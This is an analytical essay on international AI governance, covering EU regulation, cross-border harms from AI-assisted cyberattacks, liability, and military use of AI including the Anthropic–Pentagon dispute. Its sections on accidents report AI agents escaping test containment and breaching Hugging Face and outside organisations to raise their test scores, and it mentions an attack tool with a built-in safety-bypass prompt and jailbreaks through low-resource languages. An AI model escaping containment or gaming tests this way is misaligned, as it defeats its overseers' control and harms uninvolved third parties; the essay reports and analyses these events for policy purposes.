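ITIF, an American think tank, argues that strict foreign rules weaken Western companies and leave the market to China. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's competition rules for big platforms, equal to a year's work by 355 engineers. It also reports that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, though they account for 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services.

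These figures do not show that Europe lost influence over AI. The 355 engineers equal about half a percent of Meta's workforce at the time, and neither law is the AI Act. The comparison with imports is misleading because American companies serve many Europeans through subsidiaries in Ireland. ITIF is also wrong that Chinese companies have no comparable burden at home, because their chatbots must pass content tests there. Its argument is stronger for markets outside Europe. If an American company spends less on winning customers in Brazil because of its European legal costs, a Chinese competitor may win those customers.

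Supporters of strict rules can point to privacy law, where many countries followed the EU. A government that writes the first detailed law gives others a text to copy, and companies that already comply have less reason to resist it elsewhere. Light rules do not bring influence by themselves. Japan's law, for example, is among the mildest, and it requires no company to change its product.

The EU's postponements weaken this case. Parliament adopted the AI Omnibus in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendment lists missing standards as one reason for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay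 the rules without fixing the overregulation. A company deciding whether to redesign a product worldwide will hesitate if the EU may move the deadline again.

The United States had meanwhile put pressure on Europe. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on American chips if their digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. That December the US trade representative's office named Mistral among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return. The United States was using its control of scarce chips to counter the influence Europe has through the size of its market.

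It is hard to tell how much this pressure mattered. Missing standards and complaints from European industry explain the postponement better than American threats do, although the threats may have made Brussels more receptive to both. The EU kept its duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, on schedule and began enforcing them in August 2026. It would have postponed those duties if it had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington. The delay helps companies that sell hiring software or medical devices, many of them European.

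A rule's strictness alone seems to matter less than what a company would lose by ignoring it. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers to get American chips. A developer with billions in European sales has a similar reason to comply with the European Commission. The EU can therefore expect to influence companies like OpenAI and Google if it enforces the AI Act, but it will probably have little influence on Chinese laboratories that only upload their model weights, however strict the Act becomes.

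The postponement also gives other standards a chance to spread. Most of the EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, and a government that wanted to copy them today would have only one harmonised standard ready to use. ISO/IEC 42001 has been available since 2023, and the American export programme gives sellers a reason to offer NIST's security framework abroad, though the programme also accepts comparable frameworks.

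## Who bears the risk

Countries with little influence over AI rules can still be harmed by a model. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality. Releasing a powerful model early can create a large one, because most of the profit stays in the developer's country while the damage can occur anywhere with an internet connection.

### A release that pays only at home

Suppose that releasing a new American model now, instead of testing it for longer, brings the United States $6 billion and other countries $4 billion. It also carries a 2% chance of cyberattacks that cost the world $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $20 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it also suffers a quarter of the damage, the release has these effects:

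| | United States | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Net effect | +$1 billion | −$11 billion | −$10 billion |

The United States gains from the release as long as the chance of the attacks is below 2.4%, but the world gains only if it is below 1%. A small country has even less reason for caution. If the developer's country had 2% of world output and the same $6 billion to gain, it would gain from the release as long as the chance of the attacks was below 30%.

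Safety testing has the same problem. Tests that cut the chance from 2% to 1.5% would reduce expected harm by $5 billion worldwide, but by only $1.25 billion in the United States. If the delay from testing cost the country $2 billion, its government would have a selfish reason to skip the tests. These amounts are invented, and a model that helps foreign companies repair their software could bring other countries far more than $4 billion.

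### Attacks with widely available models

In November 2026 Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three on critical infrastructure operators, though without major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's national response team described agents that broke into many systems within a few hours. One tool it named, the open-source DeepSeek Harness, has a mode with a built-in prompt for bypassing the underlying model's safety limits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

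Attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and outdated software. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on such systems by 2027. A company that installs updates once a month leaves a newly published flaw open for about 15 days on average, which is a long time if an attack takes hours.

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The share in which AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself rose from 16% to 45%. These are counts of published reports, so part of the increase may come from more attention to the subject. Only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

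AI also lets less capable groups attack foreign targets. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. In November, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Such tools are fast rather than stealthy, so they leave a lot of evidence, which helps defenders somewhat.

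It is hard to say how much of this harm comes from any one country's models. The Swiss agency has not identified the attackers, and the reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 listed cases. The United States suffers too, despite its lead. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports an attack on a target in the country's aerospace sector. But the United States can at least change the rules for its own developers, while Switzerland cannot do so for American or Chinese ones.

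### Accidents in a foreign laboratory

An unreleased model can harm a country. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would raise their score on a test. According to the state's complaint, summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Agents reached the German site DseWiki and took data from Australian government websites.

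Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models breached three outside organisations during tests, and that the two it had reached had not noticed. Victims who don't know about a breach can't repair the damage or complain to a regulator.

Refusing to import a model does not protect a country from such accidents. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product, the agents could still have reached its websites. Only the developer and the governments with authority over it could have required better containment beforehand.

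The known breaches did limited damage, so they are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. They do show that containment can fail repeatedly and that the effects can cross borders within days. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, other countries would share the harm from a test they had no say in.

### Losing access to a model

Dependence on a foreign supplier creates a different risk, because losing a useful model can cause harm. When the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, it also took away tools for finding security flaws. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that hospitals, banks and utilities can use such models to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The 19 days without Fable 5 were about an eighth of the five months that defenders had between Mythos Preview and comparable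 open models.

A hospital can protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because no supplier can switch off that copy. Hugging Face did this with a Chinese model when it responded to OpenAI's agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The supplier can still stop publishing new versions, and an old model becomes less useful for defence as attackers get better ones.

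Running a model locally also requires chips. One copy of a very large open model may need eight Nvidia B300s, which cost about $320,000, excluding the rest of the server and electricity. A large bank can afford that, but a district hospital probably can't. A buyer may also need an American export licence for the chips, so a country that avoids American models can still depend on American hardware.

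### How exposed countries defend themselves

Governments differ in how early they see new models and how much help they can give to their companies:

| Country | Early access to frontier models | Help for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary government review before release | A clearinghouse for developers and infrastructure operators |
| United Kingdom | AISI often tests models before release | NCSC guidance and a planned national defence system |
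| Italy | No known national access; the EU can demand access for tests | Detailed advice on detecting agents |
| Switzerland | None known | Public warnings; companies report attacks |
| Thailand | None known | General precautions passed on from the trade press |

Britain has the strongest position of the countries that don't lead in AI. Its planned Cyber Shield system would use AI agents to find and reduce risks across the country, according to the accountants' body ICAEW. The Record reports that the NCSC has also told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Early access to models helps with both, because testers can learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

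Thailand's response team had much less information after the OpenAI incident. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* recommends strong authentication and limits on outgoing connections, and cites an article on the news site Dark Reading as its source. The advice is sound, and basic measures stop many of the attacks seen so far, but an agency that learns of a danger from the news cannot prepare for it in advance.

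A country that is home to AI developers may still be poorly defended. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration had cut the staff of CISA, the American agency that protects critical infrastructure, by a third. The White House also proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget. By June 2026, CISA was one of three agencies responsible for setting up tests of frontier models.

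### Countries with and without chips

Control over chips affects what a government can do about a dangerous model. In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divided countries into a "Compute North", with chips suitable for training advanced models, a "Compute South", with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Others use the terms more loosely. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (Winsta, 2025) defines the South by moderate access to computing, while *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the term for countries that must rent chips from the North. Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with AI data centres in 2025, about a sixth of the total.

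| | Advanced chips | Lesser chips | No AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Training runs and data centres | Local data centres that run models | Models' answers and published weights |
| Can tax | Data centres, developers' profits and sales | Local data centres and sales | Sales, if foreign sellers cooperate |
| Can switch off | Training and services on its territory | Copies running on its territory | Local access to a website or app |

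None of these countries can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Hosting chips gives a government less control if somebody else owns them. Malaysia can cut the power to a data centre full of Nvidia chips, but the United States can refuse to license the next delivery. A large market can partly make up for a lack of chips. The EU, for example, can fine a developer that trains entirely in California.

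Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" that would let countries without chips raise money from AI. It would add a percentage to the price of AI services in the country where people use them. If a country's consumers spent $50 million a year on foreign chatbots, a 10% tax would raise $5 million, while a tax on data centres would raise nothing there. The company that owns the computers would check the token counts. If this failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, examine the system from the inside.

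The proposal depends heavily on foreign cooperation. A tax office in Malawi would need figures from a cloud company in Virginia, and the American government has already threatened countries over digital taxes. Models that people run on their own computers would leave no bill to tax, a problem Irwin and colleagues acknowledge. The proposal would also exempt services sold from one business to another, so the tax would miss much of the AI economy.

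### Tests in other languages

Most published evidence on safety testing comes from English and a few other widely spoken languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, of Brown University, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, and no comparable public figure seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026.

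A later joint exercise by national AI safety institutes covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. That is a smaller gap, but ten languages are weak evidence about the thousands of others. China's filing tests do not supply the missing evidence, because they mostly cover forbidden content.

Translating a chatbot into a local language does not by itself adapt it to local conditions. It may still tell someone in danger to call an emergency number that does not exist in that country, or recommend a medicine that local clinics don't stock. Developers have little commercial reason to look for such errors in a small market. The importing country's government may have reason to look, but it may lack testers or have too little access to the model to do more than ask questions and read the answers.

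### How a weak rule moves safety work

A government can regulate a local company that turns a foreign developer's model into a product, even if it cannot regulate the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring such companies to test the modified model, add safeguards and report incidents. It warns that these companies may accidentally disable safety features or have too little access to the model to make it safe.

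Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that rules on the local company alone can even make the product less safe. In their simplest model, a general developer first raises the model to a safety level *s*₁. A specialist then adapts it and raises its safety to *s*₂. Safer products earn more, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If the two share the revenue equally, their profits are:

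- general developer: *s*₂/2 − *s*₁²
- specialist: *s*₂/2 − (*s*₂ − *s*₁)²

Without any rule, each contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The general developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work and will therefore comply. With an equal split, the formulas give these results:

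| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes this product less safe than no rule would. At the lower end of that range, safety falls by a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this version of the model whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

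Rules for both companies can make the product safer and raise both profits, because they make the specialist's promise to invest more credible. Without rules, the two companies might still agree to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it had promised.

The kind of rule that backfires is the easiest for importing countries to adopt, because they can enforce rules against the specialist but not the developer. But one small country is unlikely to change the behaviour of a developer that sells worldwide. The danger is greater if many countries, or one very large market, adopt weak rules of this kind. The EU's AI Act regulates both developers and specialists, although the EU has postponed the duties of many specialists.

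The model also assumes that customers pay more for safety. If they don't, as with safeguards that protect strangers from attack, the developer may contribute nothing even without a rule. A weak rule then displaces no voluntary work, and requiring something from the specialist is better than requiring nothing.

### Suing across borders

Victims of the recent incidents have no international court or fund to turn to. They have to find a national law that covers their loss and a defendant with money that a court can reach.

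California has the clearest rule on AI that acts by itself. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit is relying on this rule in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

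California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, surrender profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, though it could count many more violations. None of this would compensate DseWiki or the Australian government, which would have to bring their own claims.

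The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has asked both companies whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. The AI Act exempts research, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks properly. Any fine would go to public funds rather than to the victims.

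New EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product, will help some injured people. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer. A company that substantially changes a product can also be liable as its manufacturer. Businesses that lose money cannot claim under the rules, and the rules do not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory, because it was never put on the market.

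Taken together, these laws leave the parties in different positions:

| What happened | Whom the victim can most easily pursue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker misused a foreign open model | The hacker | Nobody may know who it was |
| A foreign laboratory lost control of a model | The developer | Suing abroad, or enforcing a judgment there |
| A local product based on a foreign model failed | The local company | It may be unable to recover the money from the developer |
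| A foreign government cut off a model | Probably nobody | Contract terms and governments' immunity from lawsuits |

European courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, but a judgment helps a victim only if somebody can enforce it. Small importing countries are in the weakest position, since developers may own nothing there that a court could seize.

Better access to compensation would change the calculation in the example of the $6 billion release. If foreign victims could recover just 7% of their losses from the developer, the expected payments would be about $1.05 billion, slightly more than the United States' net gain. But if the attacks happened, the developer would owe foreigners more than $50 billion, which most developers could not pay.

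## Military use

Most of the laws described so far do not apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption. In the United States, the White House's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI do not cover national security systems, and California has no power over how the Pentagon uses a model. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services for the public, and its cybersecurity and data security laws leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

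These exemptions help armies more than their suppliers. A developer that sells the same model to European businesses and an army must still test it for systemic risks, because the model is not exclusively military.

### What does bind an army

| What applies | What it requires | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Attack only military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians | Has no specific rule on AI |
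| Weapons review | Check whether a new weapon would be legal before adopting it | Governments rarely publish the results |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Senior officials approve some weapons twice | The Pentagon can waive or rewrite it |
| Procurement rules | Suppliers pass security checks and tests | Cover the purchase better than later uses |
| Supplier's terms | The buyer avoids uses that the contract forbids | Suppliers often cannot see what the buyer does |

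A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it, including China, to review their weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It is unclear which software the requirement covers. A drone that picks its own targets is plainly a weapon, but a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports may not be, even if a commander uses its summary to choose targets.

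The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials review the weapons it covers before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases. China has published no comparable directive. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it proposed a ban that would cover hardly any weapons, because it would apply only to autonomous weapons with all of five features: they are lethal, operate without human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves.

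### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A later ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the steps. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. Claude received the highest cloud authorisations for unclassified work that June, and in July Anthropic won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

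Security clearance was the slowest step, at 18 months, but the agency cleared the company rather than a particular model, so later versions did not have to repeat the wait. This favours established suppliers over new ones. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a target of getting new models to the military within 30 days of public release.

Ordinary commercial safeguards caused a smaller problem in 2025, when the standard version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Claude Gov has fewer safeguards. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or intervene, so Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual.

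### Two forbidden uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

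On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own units to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

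Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no hidden access to it once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier.

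The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on secure procurement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach".

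The majority's concerns at that hearing went beyond Anthropic. Katsas said that AI would be totally different in three months, so the terms for today's model mattered less than those for the next one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Her description also fits OpenAI's and Google's models, and it supports Amodei's argument, because a model too unpredictable for the Pentagon's computers surely can't be trusted to choose whom to kill.

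Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's better argument, which is that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps some control over lawful uses. Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude Gov, but it could withhold the next version. Other suppliers have more direct control. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

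Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government, but three cases are a small sample.

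The Pentagon lost a model it liked in the dispute, but the military still had other AI. GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within a day of the break with Anthropic. Replacing a model already in use takes longer than signing an agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's order.

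### The same route in China

Chinese military units can avoid most of these burdens by downloading open weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. In December 2024 DeepSeek's licence for V3 also forbade military use, but a month later the company released R1 under a licence without that ban.

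Public procurement notices show what the army tries to buy, but they leave out secret purchases. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle with DeepSeek's AI in February 2025, only weeks after the release of R1, though this does not show that the vehicle is in service.

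Chinese military authors are less confident than these purchases suggest. In articles that CSET reviewed in 2024, officers and defence researchers worried about untrustworthy AI, poor data and vulnerable networks. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few recent combat records of its own for training or testing a system.

| Possible delay | Claude in the United States | Open models in China |
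|---|---|---|
| Law | Little known delay | Little known delay |
| Security clearance | 18 months, once for the company | Contractors on secret projects need it, but the model's developer may not |
| Testing | Standard version refused some government requests | No published results |
| Data | Records of recent wars, mostly secret | Little recent combat experience |
| Supplier's consent | Months of talks, then a ban | Unnecessary once the weights are public |

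A Chinese company that objects to military use of its products may not be able to prevent it. The robot maker Unitree says it does not sell to the army, but in May 2024 Chinese soldiers held exercises with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's.

### What armies have used so far

Reports of autonomous weapons in war often mix different kinds of weapons. The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but seems to include drones in general, many of which people still steer. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports more limited use, citing activists who say that armies have used drones that strike independently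 in a few cases but not widely. These activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate the problem.

| Place and date | System | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones | Perhaps nothing after launch, according to UN investigators |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected fighters | Approved names, sometimes in about 20 seconds, according to the magazine +972 |
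| Ukraine, 2025 | Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to a target | Usually chose the target |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Russian V2U drones | Perhaps nothing after launch, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Venezuela and Iran, early 2026 | Claude, used by American forces | Claude's exact role is secret |

The best figures on military benefit come from Ukraine. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot, but a drone that can navigate alone can finish the flight without it. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. These figures are estimates from a war zone, not results of a controlled test.

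Exercises show less than wartime use about how AI performs in combat, but sometimes more about how it fails. In September 2023, an AI-controlled American F-16 with safety pilots aboard practised dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

### Whether fewer limits mean an earlier start

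Law is only one part of the delay before an army can use AI, so lightly regulated armies do not necessarily get it first. An army can use a capability once somebody has developed a suitable model and the army has adopted it. Suppose an American model comes out on day 0 and an equally good Chinese one on day 93, the gap in December 2026. If the Pentagon needs six months to adopt its model and the Chinese army needs two, China starts about a month earlier, but if both need the same time, China starts three months later. A follower that lags by three to eight months has to adopt models faster than the leader by at least that much to be first.

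Nobody has measured adoption times well enough to show which country adopts AI faster. Norinco's prototype and the 18-month clearance suggest that China can be fast and the United States can be slow. But American agencies were using a leading model in 2024, before the first known Chinese military use of DeepSeek.

The countries that use autonomy most in combat are not the ones with the fewest legal limits. Ukraine has joined the protocol that requires weapons reviews, and in 2026 it endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI described below. It adopted autonomous drones quickly because Russia was jamming its older ones. Russia also uses such drones and has rejected new international rules. The pressure of war seems to explain both cases better than differences in law. Israel better fits the claim that countries with fewer legal limits use autonomy more, since it has stayed out of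 both agreements and used Lavender early.

Starting early does not always bring an advantage. Suppose an army's old drones hit 15% of the time. It can switch now to a hurried autonomous version that hits 40% of the time, or keep using the old drones for three months while it tests a version that will hit 75% of the time. If it flies the same number of drones every month, waiting produces more total hits after about five months. This assumes the hurried version never improves. In practice an army learns from each flight, and a failed drone may cost only a few hundred dollars, so speed makes sense for cheap weapons aimed at military vehicles.

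Tolerating errors makes much less sense when an error kills the wrong people. Sources told +972 that Lavender, an Israeli army AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli army disputes this account and says it does not use AI to identify terrorists. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Patriot is much older than today's AI, but it could already identify and engage targets with very little human involvement.

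Accidents with military AI damage allies' trust. Many American allies must review a weapon before they adopt it, whoever built it, so they need evidence that it works as intended. A supplier that skips testing to save time may lose those sales or have to do the tests later. There are no good figures on how often this happens.

Money and political will do not guarantee quick adoption. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Because the Pentagon ordered the programme itself, the main obstacles were probably production, software and training rather than law.

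A shortage of compute affects some military uses much more than others. In the Russian V2U drone, Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer with a few percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. Export controls aimed at military users can hardly stop parts this small and common. Analysing intelligence from a whole front takes far more computing power. In 2024 Reuters found tenders in which Chinese military bodies had bought banned Nvidia chips, mostly in numbers too small to train a large model.

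Large data centres are easy to find and attack. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare them to airfields and mention Iranian drones that targeted data centres. In their model, which uses no numerical data, a country that relies on foreign chips or models risks losing them in a conflict. Chinese military units that run downloaded models avoid part of this risk. The Pentagon avoids most of the risk from foreign suppliers, but it still depends on a few American companies.

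The evidence does not show that fewer legal limits generally lead to earlier military use. In the United States, the clearest obstacle was a supplier's contract, which affected one company's models.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

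Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Israel was also opposed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

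Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides, but they are not binding. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. A year earlier, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a similar resolution, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024).

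American policy has changed as well. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it could lead to centralised global control of the technology. Another resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear weapons, received 118 votes for and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Some of them accept the principle in other forms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

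Voluntary declarations have lost support among the strongest military powers. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). The number of supporters has since grown to 45 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for countries' reluctance to sign in 2026 (Waldersee, 2026).

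| Country | A Coruña declaration | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not endorsed | Prefers voluntary norms |
| China | Not endorsed | Has proposed a ban with a very narrow definition |
| Russia | Not endorsed | Opposed |
| India | Not endorsed | Has called a treaty premature |
| Israel | Not endorsed | Opposed |

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left it.
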